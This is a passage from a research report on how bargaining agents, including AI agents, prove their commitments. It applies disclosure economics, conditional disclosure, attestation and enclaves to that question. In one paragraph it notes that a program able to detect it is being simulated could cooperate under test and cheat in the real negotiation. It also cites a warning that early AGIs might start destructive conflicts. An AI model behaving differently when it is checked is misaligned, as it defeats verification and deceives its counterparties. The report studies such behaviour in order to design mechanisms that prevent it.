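Unlike Escudé's sender, a demander doesn't lower its chance of success by aiming higher. It can double its deposit and still be certain of having proof to show. It stays near the minimum only because a larger deposit is expensive or because it wants to be able to settle if the responder holds out.

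In Escudé's model, the receiver benefits when only conclusive good news can be certified, because the sender then learns the whole truth and reveals it. By analogy, a buyer might do better with a certificate that only fully bound sellers can get than with one that has several grades, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

### Commitments whose breach is visible afterwards

The responder could avoid some of these difficulties by asking for a commitment that others can check by watching what the agent does. For example, they can check a promise not to send warships, but not a promise to approach negotiations with a different goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study such commitments, which they call "ex post verifiable", and argue that reputation or the courts can often enforce them. They add that outside enforcement of any kind seems to require something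 close to ex post verifiability.

In one example, two countries claim the same newly navigable seaway. Each can send its navy or merely announce its claim. If both only announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each loses 10.

Before acting, the countries can agree on what will follow from each combination of choices, then write their choices on paper. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", a public lottery decides what they do. Two times in three, the first country claims the full seaway with its navy while the second only announces a claim, and otherwise they swap roles. The country that uses its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1, so on average the first country still gets 5 and the second gets 2 instead of 0. The other combinations lead to outcomes that are better for both.

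If the countries write down what they would otherwise have done, neither loses by agreeing to this. Neither has to inspect how the other makes decisions, because anyone can check the lottery and see whose ships sail. An earlier scheme, in which each side gives its representative new goals, does require a way to verify those goals.

This approach works well for a promise to deliver because the buyer always finds out whether the goods arrived, without reading the seller's code or searching for hidden contracts. The seller delivers if a court judgment or lost business would cost it more than 30. Lost business is also harder to rebate than a deposit, because there is usually no single recipient who could agree to give it back.

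A demand for 70 is less suitable. If the responder yields, it never learns whether the demander would have refused 50, so a successful bluff goes undetected. Others can detect a breach only if the responder holds out, the demander settles, and they can see the price. Before it risks holding out, the responder still has to judge whether the demander values its reputation at more than 50.

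## What if proving is costly or impossible for some committed agents?

A bound agent may stay silent because proving its commitment is too costly or because it has no proof. Unbound agents can then use either reason as an excuse for their own silence. Economists' models of sellers from the 1980s cover both cases and show how credible that excuse is. The numbers in this section's examples of sellers and demanders are again illustrative.

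### When proof has a price

Suppose a good's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, buyers pay the expected quality, and proving quality costs c. A seller of quality x ends up with x − c if it discloses and with P, the price of an unproven good, if it doesn't. It therefore discloses when x is at least P + c. Call this cutoff T. The silent sellers have qualities between 0 and T, so they average T/2, and buyers pay that for an unproven good. At the cutoff, disclosing and staying silent bring the same amount:

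T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

If proof costs 0.1, sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent and get 0.1 each. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses, because even the best seller would keep no more than the 0.5 that buyers pay when everyone is silent.

When proof is free, the best silent seller leaves the group whenever it is better than the group's average, but when proof costs c, it has to be better by at least c. The gap between the best silent seller and the average is T/2, which shrinks as sellers leave, and unraveling stops when the gap falls below c.

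*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) used a model of this kind to ask whether markets give businesses enough reason to disclose, and Verrecchia published another in 1983. Jovanovic concluded that businesses disclose too much, and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure instead of making disclosure compulsory. In the example with c at 0.1, four sellers in five pay for proof, at an average cost of 0.08 per good sold. Goods still sell for 0.5 on average, as they would if nobody disclosed, so sellers as a group gain nothing from the 0.08. Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, points out that a firm in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose. Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

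### When some sellers have nothing to show

Cost doesn't explain every silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In the model that grew out of his paper, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. According to Smith, the model also covers managers who are informed but can't show it convincingly. A bound agent without proof is in the same position as those informed managers.

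Suppose half of sellers at every quality level have evidence of their quality and can show it for free. If all of them showed it, buyers would conclude that a silent seller had no evidence and pay it the average, 0.5. A seller with evidence that its quality was 0.1 would then do better to stay silent. Full disclosure therefore can't last, and there is again a cutoff T below which sellers with evidence don't show it.

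The silent group now has two parts. Sellers without evidence make up half of the market and average 0.5. Sellers hiding evidence make up T/2 of the market and average T/2. The price of an unproven good is the average over both:

P = (½ × ½ + T/2 × T/2) / (½ + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T).

A seller at the cutoff gets the same either way, so P = T. This gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

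Sellers without evidence are worth 0.5 on average but get only 0.41, because worse sellers pose as them. Those worse sellers average about 0.21 but also get 0.41.

If a share m of sellers lacks evidence, the same steps give T = √m / (1 + √m).

| Sellers without evidence | Sellers with evidence stay silent if their quality is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 |

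Because of the square root, a few sellers who lack evidence make it possible for many others to withhold theirs. When one seller in a hundred lacks evidence, nearly a tenth of the others can withhold it.

A sender may also have only some of the evidence. Jiang describes a 2003 model by Shin in which a sender holds good and bad signals and can choose which to show. A receiver who sees only good signals can't tell whether the sender is hiding bad ones or never had any.

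Agents that hide evidence are sometimes found out later. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news from another source. If the manager then releases information showing that matters aren't as bad as the investors feared, they can conclude that the manager had been withholding it. Similarly, if a demander says it has no proof but produces one when the responder refuses the demand, the responder can conclude that the demander had been withholding it.

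### Treating both as a random cost

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations. Each seller has its own cost of disclosure, which buyers can't see, and the model treats a seller without evidence as having an infinite cost. In the earlier example, the two problems together make silence more common than either does alone. If half of sellers have no evidence and the rest must pay 0.1 to disclose, the cutoff rises to about 0.52.

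Their model also shows that a cost doesn't always prevent unraveling. If the worst possible good is worth 0, an equilibrium in which everyone discloses exists exactly when no seller's cost is greater than the value of its good. A fixed cost of 0.1 rules out this equilibrium because some goods are worth less than 0.1.

The market can still unravel completely when the cost of proof is proportional to the good's value. Suppose a certifier charges a quarter of what the good is worth, so a seller who proves that its good is worth x keeps 0.75x. If buyers paid P for an unproven good, sellers with goods worth less than 4P/3 would stay silent. Those goods are worth only 2P/3 on average, which is less than buyers are paying, so the price falls. The same happens at every price above 0, so every seller ends up paying for proof.

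Even a fixed cost of proving may not stop unraveling if extremely bad goods are common enough. In one of the paper's examples, the best silent seller's good is always worth at least 1 more than the average among silent sellers, however many have already left that group. Any cost below 1 is therefore worth paying, and unraveling has no natural stopping point.

Some markets have several equilibria, with different amounts of disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues expect the one with the least disclosure. They imagine a seller asking very sceptical buyers to treat silence as they would in a less sceptical equilibrium. Every seller that would gain from this has a reason to ask, and these are the same sellers that would be silent in the less sceptical equilibrium. Buyers who agree will therefore pay the right price on average.

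Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could issue earnings forecasts. In models with a single cutoff, companies never publish news below it, but these companies often published bad news. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.8 standard deviations of earnings surprises, with a standard deviation of 4.0 on the same scale. The estimated price of a silent company was only 0.11 below expectations on that scale. When costs vary this much, silence reveals little about any one company, though the estimates assume that costs are unrelated to how good the news is.

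### Paying to prove a commitment

In the division of 100, suppose 60% of demanders are bound, and each of them can prove it at the same cost, which is above 0 and below 70. If nobody randomises, there are two equilibria, as there were when proof was free and half of demanders were bound.

In the first case, every bound demander proves its commitment, and unproven claims fail. A bound demander that didn't pay for proof would get 0, because the responder would assume it was unbound and hold out. In the second case, nobody proves anything and unproven claims succeed, so a demander that paid for proof would get the same 70 and lose what the proof cost.

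If proof costs 10, the averages are as follows.

| | Bound demanders prove | Nobody proves |
|---|---|---|
| Bound demander | 60 | 70 |
| Unbound demander | 50 | 70 |
| Responder | 38 | 30 |
| Spent on proof, per meeting | 6 | 0 |

When proof was free, bound demanders would show it if there was even a slight risk of meeting a stubborn responder. When proof costs 10, they show it only if that risk exceeds one in seven. At that cost, all demanders prefer the outcome without proof. The argument of Bertomeu and colleagues seems to support that outcome too, because every demander would ask the responder to accept unproven claims, and 60% of demanders would be telling the truth. But their theorem is about prices and doesn't cover a responder that can only yield or hold out.

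When only 20 demanders in 100 are bound, the second equilibrium disappears. The responder doesn't give in to unproven claims, so a bound demander gets 0 without proof and 70 with it, and is willing to pay up to 70 for the proof.

Jovanovic's complaint about excessive disclosure applies when 60% of demanders are bound, but not when 20% are. With 60% bound, proof at a cost of 10 gains the responder 8 per meeting and loses demanders 14 on average. The net loss of 6 is the money spent on proof. With 20% bound, proof saves deals that would otherwise break down. Even at a cost of 60, a bound demander ends up with 10 and the responder with 30, while both would get nothing without proof.

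A much smaller cost deters demanders that can choose whether to bind themselves, because the combined cost of binding and proof must stay within the earlier limit of 20. The same limit applies to promises, since the seller in the delivery example earns only 20 when it keeps its word. A proof costing 30 would be useless to that honest seller but well worth buying for a demander that was already bound and facing a sceptical responder.

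### Bound demanders that can't prove it

Now let proof be free again, but available to only a share a of bound demanders. The others are just as firmly bound and have nothing to show. If 60% of all demanders are bound and everyone who can prove it does, the silent group contains 0.6(1 − a) that are bound and 0.4 that aren't. The responder keeps yielding to silent demanders as long as

0.6(1 − a) / (1 − 0.6a) ≥ 0.4, that is, when a ≤ 5/9.

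Up to that point, unproven claims still work, and unbound demanders collect 70 by making them. Just above it, the responder does better by holding out against anyone without proof. The four-ninths of bound demanders that lack proof still refuse to settle, so about 27 in every 100 meetings suddenly end with nothing for either side.

| Bound demanders that can prove it | Share of silent demanders that are bound | Responder's reply to silence | Breakdowns per 100 meetings | Responder's average |
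|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | Yields | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | 43% | Yields | 0 | 30 |
| 60% | 37.5% | Holds out | 24 | 30.8 |
| 80% | 23% | Holds out | 12 | 34.4 |
| 100% | 0% | Holds out | 0 | 38 |

At 60%, the responder gains less than 1 per meeting from its scepticism, while the demanders' average falls from 70 to 45.2. Bound demanders without proof can't avoid this by asking for a little less, because they have bound themselves not to accept less than 70.

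The responder is wrong about each of those 24 demanders, but holding out is still its best policy given what it can see. It could make a worse mistake by applying the lesson of the five sellers when few bound demanders can prove their commitment. Suppose only 30% can, and the responder still treats every silent demander as unbound. More than half of the silent demanders are bound, so negotiations break down 42 times in 100. The responder averages 25.4, less than the 30 it would get by yielding to everyone.

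If a share p of demanders is bound, the limit on a is (p − 0.4) / (0.6p). This is one-third when half are bound and about 93% when nine in ten are. When p is below 0.4, the responder holds out against a silent demander even when a is zero, so giving more bound demanders a way to prove their commitment only reduces breakdowns.

Missing proof can also determine which equilibrium occurs. Suppose 60% of demanders are bound and a, the share of them who can prove it, is at most 5/9. The sceptical equilibrium, in which unproven claims fail, is then no longer possible, because demanders who show no proof are too likely to be bound even if everyone who can show proof does. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model where disclosure is costly and some senders can't disclose at all. In that model, several equilibria survive only when inability to disclose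 is very rare. In the division of 100, the sceptical equilibrium disappears only when at least four-ninths of bound demanders lack proof.

### Spending money instead of showing proof

A bound demander without proof might still convince the responder by wasting money. Bertomeu and colleagues construct such an equilibrium for sellers. A seller that can't afford verification publicly spends an amount equal to its good's value on a report that verifies nothing, and buyers infer the quality from the spending. Overspending gains the seller nothing, because the price rises only by the amount spent. These sellers end up with nothing after costs, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that they would naturally settle on this outcome.

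A demander would keep more. Suppose the responder refuses to yield to unproven claims, and the demander publicly destroys 25 of its own money. If the responder then yields, a bound demander ends up with 45 instead of 0. An unbound demander would also end up with 45, but it could have had 50 by settling, so it has no reason to destroy the money. The responder can therefore infer that a demander willing to destroy 25 is bound, without verifying this directly.

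Burning money doesn't work for promises. A seller that intends to deliver earns 20 from the sale, while one that intends to cheat earns 50, so the cheat can afford to burn more. No agent would bind itself just to make a demand this way either, because the 45 left after burning the money is less than an even split. The method suits only demanders that were already bound for some other reason and have the money to burn.

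### Which AI agents would have no proof?

The methods of proof suggest some likely candidates, though secret weights may be less of an obstacle than they seem. A company that won't release its model can't let a responder test a copy of it. But it can still put a gate in front of the model, and then it has to show only the gate's code. (Some firms will be reluctant to reveal even that much.)

Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Remote attestation needs a processor that supports it, and an agent running on an older server or an ordinary laptop may not have one. Forough and colleagues cite an industry survey of organisations, which weren't a sample of bargaining agents. If bound demanders had adopted the technology at the same rate as those organisations, *a* would be 0.18, and bare claims would still work. If all the trials in the survey led to adoption, *a* would rise to 0.75, and 15 meetings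 in 100 would break down.

Escrow both binds an agent and proves that it is bound, so an agent that can't raise the deposit isn't bound by escrow. A responder that infers this from the agent's silence is right. Treating the agent as uncommitted is unfair only if something else binds it, such as an owner who would be furious at a settlement or a company rule that outsiders can't read. Such commitments may be real, but a program has no way to check them.

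Such agents would do better if the responder could see that they had no means of proof. Suppose it knows which demanders run on unsupported hardware, and 60% of those are bound. It then yields to their bare claims and holds out only against silent demanders that could have shown proof, so no negotiation breaks down. But unbound demanders now get 70 on unsupported hardware and 50 on supported hardware, so moving is worth up to 20 to them. Once enough of them have moved, fewer than 40% of demanders on unsupported hardware are bound, and the responder stops accepting the excuse. An inability to prove something is therefore a good excuse only when the agent didn't choose it. Dranove and Jin report a similar concern about compulsory disclosure, that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all.

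### Would a common standard make silence more telling?

If nearly every agent could use a standard for proving commitments, an agent's silence would be harder to attribute to being unable to prove its commitment. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes this effect in Dye's model, where senders disclose more as they become more likely to have evidence, and the market unravels completely when everyone is certain to have it.

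For commitments, partial adoption of a proof standard could be worse than either no adoption or full adoption. Suppose 60% of demanders are bound, and a standard raises the share of them who can prove it from 50% to 60%. If everyone able to show proof did so, breakdowns would rise from 0 to 24 in 100. Wider adoption would then reduce breakdowns, but they wouldn't fall below 5 in 100 until more than 91% of bound demanders could use the standard. The responder also has to know what share of bound demanders can prove their commitment. If it thinks 80% can when only 30% can, it makes the harmful mistake described above.

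Giving every agent access to the standard doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it, either, because the equilibrium without proof survives if proof costs anything at all. For that to change, responders would have to start refusing unproven claims, and the first to do so would earn 20 on average instead of 30 until demanders changed their habits.

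## What if proving a commitment reveals other secrets?

An agent with a free and perfect proof may still stay silent if the proof would also reveal something the other side could exploit. For example, a country that lets inspectors confirm the strength of its army may also show them where it is vulnerable. The payoffs in this section's examples are illustrative unless they come from a named paper.

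### An inspection that shows too much

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries close to war over territory. Country 1 offers a split. If country 2 rejects it, they fight, the winner takes all the territory, and both suffer losses from the fighting. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it won't guess. Inspectors could find out how strong the army is, but they would also find the weak point.

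Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 60 from fighting and a weak one expects 20, so neither will accept less than that. If country 1 offers 60, it avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak, but when country 2 is strong they fight, and country 1 expects only 20. With x as the chance that country 2 is strong, the low offer is better when

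80(1 − x) + 20x > 40, that is, when x < 2/3.

An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), gives the general condition. If a strong country 2 wins with probability p_S and a weak one with probability p_W, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of fighting, country 1 makes the low offer when

x < (p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂).

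Suppose one country in five is strong. Country 1 offers 20, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 2 could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, since country 1 would then offer 60. But country 1 would also attack the weak point, gaining 5 while country 2 lost 15. Country 2 would end up with 45, less than the 60 it expects from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out.

A weak country refuses inspection too, so country 1 learns nothing from the refusal. A much smaller secret would have the same effect, because country 1 never offers a proven strong country more than the 60 it could get by fighting. The strong country therefore gains nothing from inspection, and even a small loss is enough to make it refuse.

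### From armies to source code

The example is about strength, not a commitment, but DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that advanced AI agents may face similar problems. To prove a commitment, an agent might have to share its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network whose parts don't separate cleanly, and so expose information that others could exploit.

In the division of 100, suppose a bound demander can prove its commitment only by revealing all its code, including a flaw that, once exposed, would make it lose 2 in each of its next 50 negotiations. Proof would gain it 70 from a responder that refuses unproven claims, but it would lose 100 later. It therefore stays silent, and the talks break down even though the demander is bound and could have proved it without paying a fee.

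To the responder, this demander looks like one that has no proof. If 60% of demanders are bound and half of those have a secret this valuable, the responder should yield to a demander that offers no proof, as it did when half of bound demanders had none. A certificate costs the same whatever the responder does afterwards, but revealing a secret harms the demander only if someone uses it.

### When the other side sets the terms

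Revealing a secret can also hurt an agent in the deal it is negotiating. In the delivery example, the buyer paid a fixed price of 50 for goods that cost the seller 30 to supply. Suppose instead that the buyer names a price after reading the seller's code. If the code proves that the seller will deliver but also contains its reserve price of 30, the buyer will offer 30 and keep the whole gain from the trade. If the seller had to pay anything to bind itself, it wouldn't do so, and there would be no trade.

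More generally, suppose the goods are worth 80 to the buyer, sellers' costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80, and every seller can prove that it will deliver. A buyer that doesn't know a seller's cost does best to offer 40. A seller with a cost of 30 then earns 10, but it would earn nothing if it proved its cost. No seller gains by revealing everything, so the market never starts to unravel.

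A vaguer proof can help some sellers. Sellers with costs above 40 won't sell at a price of 40. If they all prove only that their costs are at least 40, the buyer's best offer to them is 60, and those with costs below 60 can sell at a profit. The buyer still offers 40 to the sellers who prove nothing, so they lose nothing, and the buyer's average gain rises from 20 to 25. A seller that tried to get a higher offer by proving that its cost was at least 50 would fail if the buyer assumed that the cost was exactly 50.

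Demanders can have the same problem. In the earlier case where the responder offered everyone 70, a demander bound to refuse only offers below 60 would lose 10 by showing its code.

### Looking too eager to prove it

An agent that others already trust may avoid offering proof because offering it could look insecure. Economists call this *countersignalling*. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that it can occur even when disclosure is free, provided the audience has some information of its own about the agent.

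In one example, a sender's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender can prove only that its quality meets some standard, such as 0.4. The receiver has also heard either a good or a bad report about the sender, and the chance of a good report equals the sender's quality. If nobody discloses, the receiver estimates quality at 2/3 after a good report and 1/3 after a bad one. A sender of quality 0.4 can therefore expect an estimate of about 0.47, and one of quality 0.9 about 0.63.

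Suppose the receiver thinks that anyone who shows the certificate has only just met the standard. The receiver then estimates 0.4 for any sender who shows it, so every sender does better by staying silent. The receiver's suspicion is reasonable, because senders that barely qualify can expect the worst reports and so have the most to gain from a certificate. In this example, it is stable for everyone to stay silent whenever the standard is below one-half.

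When reports distinguish the best senders more sharply, Harbaugh and To find an equilibrium in which only senders between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate. Senders above 0.87 stay silent and rely on their reports, while those below 0.4 stay silent because they don't qualify. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the standard is high enough, expectations are low enough, or there are enough different grades.

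They also looked at how academics with doctorates used titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in 26 economics departments in one US state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 academics used a title in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at the other universities. That fits the theory, although departments may simply have different customs.

This risk arises with proofs that show only a minimum level of reliability, not with a perfect proof that an agent is bound, which leaves no doubt about the commitment. Suppose buyers have heard good reports about a seller and think it 90% likely to deliver, so they will pay 72 for goods worth 80. If the seller shows a certificate that guarantees only a 70% chance of delivery, buyers may suspect that it needed the certificate and offer 56. An agent without a good reputation still needs to show its proof. When only one demander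 in five is bound, a bound demander that stays silent gets nothing.

### Disclosing only to a party that has bound itself

The strong country in the war example doesn't mind country 1 knowing its strength, but it fears what country 1 will do with the rest of the information. It could therefore wait to admit inspectors until country 1 has committed to offer a fair share and not to exploit the weak point. This is *conditional disclosure*, in which an agent reveals private information only to a party that has committed to how it will use that information.

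In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, country 1 commits to offering country 2 a share equal to country 2's chance of winning a war. If country 2 is strong, it gets 70 and country 1 keeps 30, so each gets 10 more than it would by fighting. Clifton describes a version in which the countries replace the war with a lottery that country 2 wins with the same probability.

Other agreements would also prevent the war. Country 1 could commit to offering country 2 exactly what it could get by fighting, which is 60 if country 2 is strong and 20 if it is weak.

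| | No inspection | Inspection without conditions | Conditional, with shares of 70 or 30 | Conditional, with shares of 60 or 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong country 2 | 60 | 45 | 70 | 60 |
| Weak country 2 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Country 1, on average | 68 | 77 | 62 | 72 |

Both conditional agreements avoid all the waste, but the two sides disagree about which is better. With shares of 70 or 30, country 1 does worse on average than it would without inspection, because it gives a weak country more than necessary.

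### What the theorem says

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result about which outcomes conditional disclosure can support. Each player submits a *device*, which determines who learns that player's secrets and how the player acts, depending on the devices the others have submitted. If every player submits the agreed device, they all share their secrets with each other and carry out an agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the others tell that player nothing and punish it.

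The theorem applies to payoffs that satisfy two conditions. Let t be all the players' private information, or types, and let t_j be player j's type. Let u_j be player j's payoff and x_j(t_j) the payoff player j expects after learning t_j.

The payoffs are *feasible* if some plan μ, which can depend on everyone's type and can use a shared lottery, produces them:

x_j(t_j) = E[u_j(t, μ) | t_j] for every player j and every type t_j.

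They are *interim individually rational* if the other players have a punishment τ₋ⱼ that would leave player j no better off, whatever its type and whatever action a_j it took in reply:

x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, (a_j, τ₋ⱼ)) | t_j] for every type t_j.

"Interim" means that player j knows its own type but not the others'. The theorem is that

x is an equilibrium payoff of the commitment game ⇔ x is feasible and interim individually rational.

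Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. In one direction, the proof is that if player j submits a different device, the others share their secrets among themselves and use them to carry out τ₋ⱼ. Player j then gets at most x_j, so it has no reason to switch. The others don't need to know player j's type to punish it, but they must hide their own types from it, because the second condition assumes that player j is still uncertain about those types. In the other direction, a player that got less than it could secure against any punishment would submit a device that secured more.

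In the war example, country 1 averages 62 with shares of 70 or 30, but it would average only 52 if country 2 fought whatever the offer. The theorem therefore allows even an agreement that country 1 likes less than having no inspection, because the threat to fight can hold country 1 to it.

An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covers players who can make conditional commitments but can't verify each other's types. Her equilibria also have to be *incentive compatible*, meaning no player would gain by lying about its type. Shares of 70 or 30 fail that test because a weak country would claim to be strong. With conditional disclosure, country 2 can't lie this way because it has to show its strength to get the agreed share.

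### Who discloses first?

Conditional disclosure can easily become circular. Suppose country 1 will commit only if country 2 will disclose, and country 2 will disclose only if country 1 will commit. If each country's device waits for the other's output before producing its own, neither ever produces one.

The devices in the theorem avoid this by checking which device the other player submitted, instead of predicting what it will do. Player i discloses to player j if and only if j's device is the agreed one. But like Tennenholtz's program, these devices punish any device that is written differently, even one that would always behave the same way.

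DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that runs the other players' programs to check whether they would disclose and follow the plan. Like the simulation-based programs described earlier, it skips this check with a small probability ε and simply discloses and cooperates. All the programs use the same random numbers to decide when to skip the check, so copies of the program stop simulating together. The programs have no access to how many simulations deep they are, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real negotiation.

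The price is that a cheat can sometimes exploit the program's unconditional cooperation. The paper shows that a player can gain at most

ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by switching to another program, where ū is the largest payoff available to any player. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of ū, and if ε is 5%, it is about 11%.

### What the agents would need

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their theorem as an ideal and wrote in 2023 that the abilities it requires were "inaccessible to current systems". Each agent must be able to verify the other's commitments and private information, and both need a source of randomness they trust. They don't need a third party to judge or enforce the bargain.

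Sharing code is also risky because a reader may find the secrets in it before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Agents could instead put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code but report only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

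The agents' developers may also have to coordinate in advance. In their work on voluntary commitment, Zhu and colleagues object that requiring agents to reveal commitment strategies or source code may be impractical and may make different agents' commitments incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge the risk of incompatibility and add that independently trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments.

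Even agents that understood each other perfectly could fail to agree on a plan. If country 1's device is set to require shares of 60 or 20 and country 2's is set to require 70 or 30, the devices don't match, so a strong country 2 discloses nothing and the countries fight. Clifton suggests that agents could commit in advance to another round of bargaining if their first commitments clash. He also warns that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can disclose in this way, or might fall behind rivals if they took the time to develop more transparent successors.

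A more basic obstacle to proving threats is that a demander with a secret needs the responder's help. It can't safely prove its commitment until the responder has bound itself not to exploit what it sees. A buyer who wants a promise to be real has good reason to agree to that. But with threats, if demanders commit only when they can prove it, the responder would rather not help, because in the earlier examples it gets 50 without proof and at most 46 on average with it.

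### Proving only the relevant fact

It would be simpler for country 2 to prove its strength without revealing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that unraveling works again if it can do this. A strong country then has no reason to hide its strength, so country 1 can treat a refusal to prove it as a sign of weakness. Neither side has to agree to any conditions first.

This may not work if the fact itself reveals the secret. In another of their examples, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and the stronger they are, the higher they camp. If there is a battle, the attackers want to land close to the camp, while the villagers, who live at the foot of the mountain, want them to land as far up as possible. Proof that the warriors were weak would also show that the camp was low, which would draw the attackers closer to the village. The village can prove any true statement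 about the camp's position, but in the equilibrium they describe, it discloses only when the warriors' strength is above about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, about 62% of the time, it stays silent and fights.

It may be easier to prove a commitment without revealing other secrets than to do the same for an army's strength. The small gate described earlier lets a demander prove that it can't sign for less than 70 while keeping its language model private. Another option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. A bound seller could use one to prove that it must deliver, without showing its costs.

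But the verifier has to know which statement to ask about. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a buyer who learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. Everything the seller proved was true, as was everything proved by the demander that showed it had a deposit but did not mention the rebate. The paper also notes that the proven fact may itself be valuable. During the Second World War, for example, confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

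### Negotiating inside an enclave

Stephenson and colleagues propose letting AI agents see everything, but only inside an enclave. Their paper is about inventors, who may have to describe an idea to sell it but can't stop a buyer from using the description without paying. The buyer and seller each send an agent into the enclave, and the buyer's agent has a limited budget. The seller's agent reveals the invention, and they negotiate a price. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

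Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing and gets 40, while the buyer gets nothing. Inside the enclave, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the buyer pays 70 and gains 30. If the seller can get a share α of the full value by developing the invention alone, the price in the model is (1 + α)/2 of that value.

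The agents don't have to be perfect. The budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and the seller's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one example, the budget limit allows the buyer's agent to make errors up to 50% larger before the buyer stops profiting on average.

The enclave may not be secure enough for the most valuable secrets. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among enclaves from different providers, so that several providers would have to collude to steal it. Even then, their model has a limit on the secret's value above which theft would be profitable, and a seller whose invention is worth more than that reveals only part of it.

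To check a commitment, the responder's agent could read the demander's entire code inside the enclave and send out just one word, "bound" or "unbound". The responder would then know whether to yield, without learning about the flaw that could make the demander lose 100 later. Negotiating a price is riskier. A buyer's agent that found a reserve price of 30 could offer 30 before leaving the enclave, and the seller would lose its profit even though no code got out. Preventing this requires binding the buyer's agent to a rule for dividing the gain before it reads anything.

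If enclaves like this became cheap and secure, and the responder had offered to use one, an agent could no longer explain its silence just by saying it had secrets to protect, unless those secrets were worth more than the enclave could safely protect.

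## What if the other side does not look at the proof?

So far, this report has assumed that the responder reads every proof it receives. But reading takes effort, and a responder may do better if demanders know that it won't read their proofs. Proof is also little use when both sides have already committed to demands that add up to more than 100. The figures are illustrative unless they come from a named paper.

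### What is a check worth?

Suppose 20 of every 100 demanders are bound and send real proofs, while the other 80 send files that look like proofs but would fail a check. A responder that doesn't check can yield to everyone and get 30, or hold out against everyone and average 40. A responder that checks yields only to bound demanders, so it averages 46 minus the cost of checking. It therefore checks only if that cost is below 6.

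If a check costs 7, bound demanders get nothing, even though their proofs are free to show and impossible to forge. A bound demander would pay the 7 itself, because it would end up with 63 instead of 0. An unbound demander wouldn't make the same offer if it expected the responder to check, because it would lose the 7 and still have to settle for 50.

The limit depends on p, the share of demanders that are bound. When p is below 0.4, the responder refuses a demander it hasn't checked. A check saves it 30 if the demander is bound, so checking is worth 30p. When p is above 0.4, the responder yields if it doesn't check. A check gains it 20 if the demander is unbound, so checking is worth 20(1 − p).

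| Demanders that are bound | Most the responder would pay for a check |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 40% | 12 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

For software, the check may cost almost nothing, as with Solberg's proofs of computation. But the responder also has to find out who else can sign for the demander and whether anyone can cancel the deposit, which may take an expert several hours. The limit of 6 is $6 when the two sides are dividing $100, and $60,000 when they are dividing $1 million.

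### A responder that already knows the answer

A responder gains very little from checking if it is almost sure what it will find. This causes trouble when demanders choose whether to bind themselves, because the responder can often predict their choice.

Suppose any demander can bind itself at a cost of 5 and prove it for free. If checking were free too, every demander would bind itself and end up with 65. Now suppose checking costs the responder 1. If the responder expects every demander to be bound, it yields without checking and saves the 1. But a demander that expects no check does better to send a fake proof and save the 5, so universal commitment can't last. If neither side randomises, the only stable outcome is that no demander binds itself, the responder holds out without looking, and they split the 100 evenly.

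The same thing happens if a check costs 0.01. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied games in which one player moves first and the other must pay to see the move. In every equilibrium where neither player randomises, the first mover gains nothing from going first, however small the payment.

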